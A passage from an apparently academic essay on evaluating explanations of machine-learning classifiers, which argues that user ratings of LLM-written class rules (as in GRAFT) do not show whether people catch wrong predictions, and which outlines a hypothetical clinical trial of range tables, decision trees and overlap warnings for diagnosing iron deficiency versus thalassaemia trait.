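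Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest including information about the model's errors in the explanation. An overlap warning could include, for instance, the number of tested flowers in this region that the classifier got wrong, such as four of 26. This would give readers information that neither the rule nor the class ranges contain, and would keep them from treating every marked case as a probable mistake.

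### What ratings measure

In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) collected ratings for 34 class rules written by an LLM. The rules describe how a neural network classifies linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. For each class, their method finds the features that most influence the network's predictions, and the LLM turns these into a short description. One rule describes papers on reinforcement learning by words such as "reward", "policy" and "agent".

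Graduate students and collaborators rated the rules from 1 to 5. Across five datasets, average scores ranged from 4.38 to 4.79 for accuracy and from 4.17 to 4.52 for usefulness in auditing a model. But the raters saw only the dataset's name, the class, its five most important features and the rule. They could judge whether the rule fitted the features and sounded right for the class, but they saw no predictions, so they could not test whether the rule helped them catch wrong ones.

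The ratings also barely distinguish one rule from another, since 93% of them were 4 or 5. Sahoo and Mishra emphasise that pairs of raters were within one point of each other 86.9% of the time, but chance would produce about the same agreement. If two people each independently give a 4 or 5 in 93% of cases, both do so in 0.93² = 86% of cases, which puts their scores at most one point apart.

Sahoo and Mishra also ran a more informative test that did not involve people. They added an artificial feature that was strongly associated with one class and retrained the network. In all 11 versions, their method ranked the artificial feature among the top three for that class. The natural next step would be to give people rules from networks with and without such a feature and count how often they notice it.

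Other studies have compared ratings directly with performance. In the first insulin experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how well they predicted the computer's advice (r = −0.007). Among people who judged beer reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate.

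Ratings can still be useful for other purposes. In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) tested an LLM classifier for social media comments whose prompt contains written criteria, much as LML-DAP's contains a range table. All 16 participants preferred Promptimizer's way of revising the criteria to a fully automatic one and found the revisions easier to interpret, though the classifiers performed about equally well. People who maintain a filter may reasonably care about ease of interpretation, but these ratings don't show that they can tell which comments the filter gets wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

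### A trial of range tables

In a direct test, experts would judge predictions in a field where they have relevant knowledge but can't see the answer at a glance. One suitable task is to distinguish iron deficiency from thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition. Both cause small red blood cells, and their values on a routine blood count overlap. Further laboratory tests can settle the diagnosis, so the researchers would know the right answer for each patient.

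They would write two simple programs. One applies a range table and chooses the nearest class average when a patient fits both classes or neither. The other applies a decision tree with three comparisons. Both contain the same kind of planted fault, such as a bound for the red-cell count that is too low. The trial would use only patients to whom both programs give the same diagnosis, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with flats. Every doctor could then see the same 40 patients and the same 40 predictions, 10 of them wrong. The groups would differ only in what accompanies the predictions:

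- no explanation
- a faithful range table, with the faulty bound that the program applies
- an unfaithful range table, with the correct ranges from patient records, which the program does not follow
- the small decision tree
- the faithful range table with overlap warnings

The researchers would tell the doctors only afterwards that a table might be unfaithful. Clinicians in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* similarly received explanations with shuffled reasons in 10 cases without knowing it.

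Each doctor would accept or reject every prediction. The main scores are the share of the 10 wrong predictions the doctor rejects, the share of the 30 correct ones the doctor rejects, and the time per case. Suppose one doctor catches seven errors and raises nine false alarms, while another catches six and raises three. The second makes more correct decisions, 33 against 28. But the first does better if a missed error is more than six times as bad as a false alarm, so the researchers should decide before the trial how to weigh missed errors against false alarms.

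A test of the warnings could use cases in which six of the wrong predictions and 10 of the correct ones lie in the overlap. If doctors with warnings catch more of the six marked errors but fewer of the four unmarked ones than doctors without them, they have wrongly taken a missing warning as a sign that the prediction is correct. Rejections of the 10 marked but correct predictions would show the harm done by false alarms.

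The trial would need many doctors. Suppose the share of errors caught varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 15 points. If they compare each of the first three explanations with none, and the table with warnings with the same table without them, they need about

n = 2 × (2.50 + 0.84)² × 0.20²/0.15² ≈ 40

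doctors per group, or 200 in all. The figure 2.50 allows for making four comparisons. Having each doctor try several explanations would reduce the number, but someone who had already seen the correct ranges might remember them when judging with the faulty table.

Comparing the two plain tables would be the most informative. If doctors catch more errors with the faithful table than with the unfaithful one, knowing how the program decides helps them. If they catch more with the unfaithful table, the benefit comes from correct facts about patients, which a hospital could print on a reference card without using an LLM.
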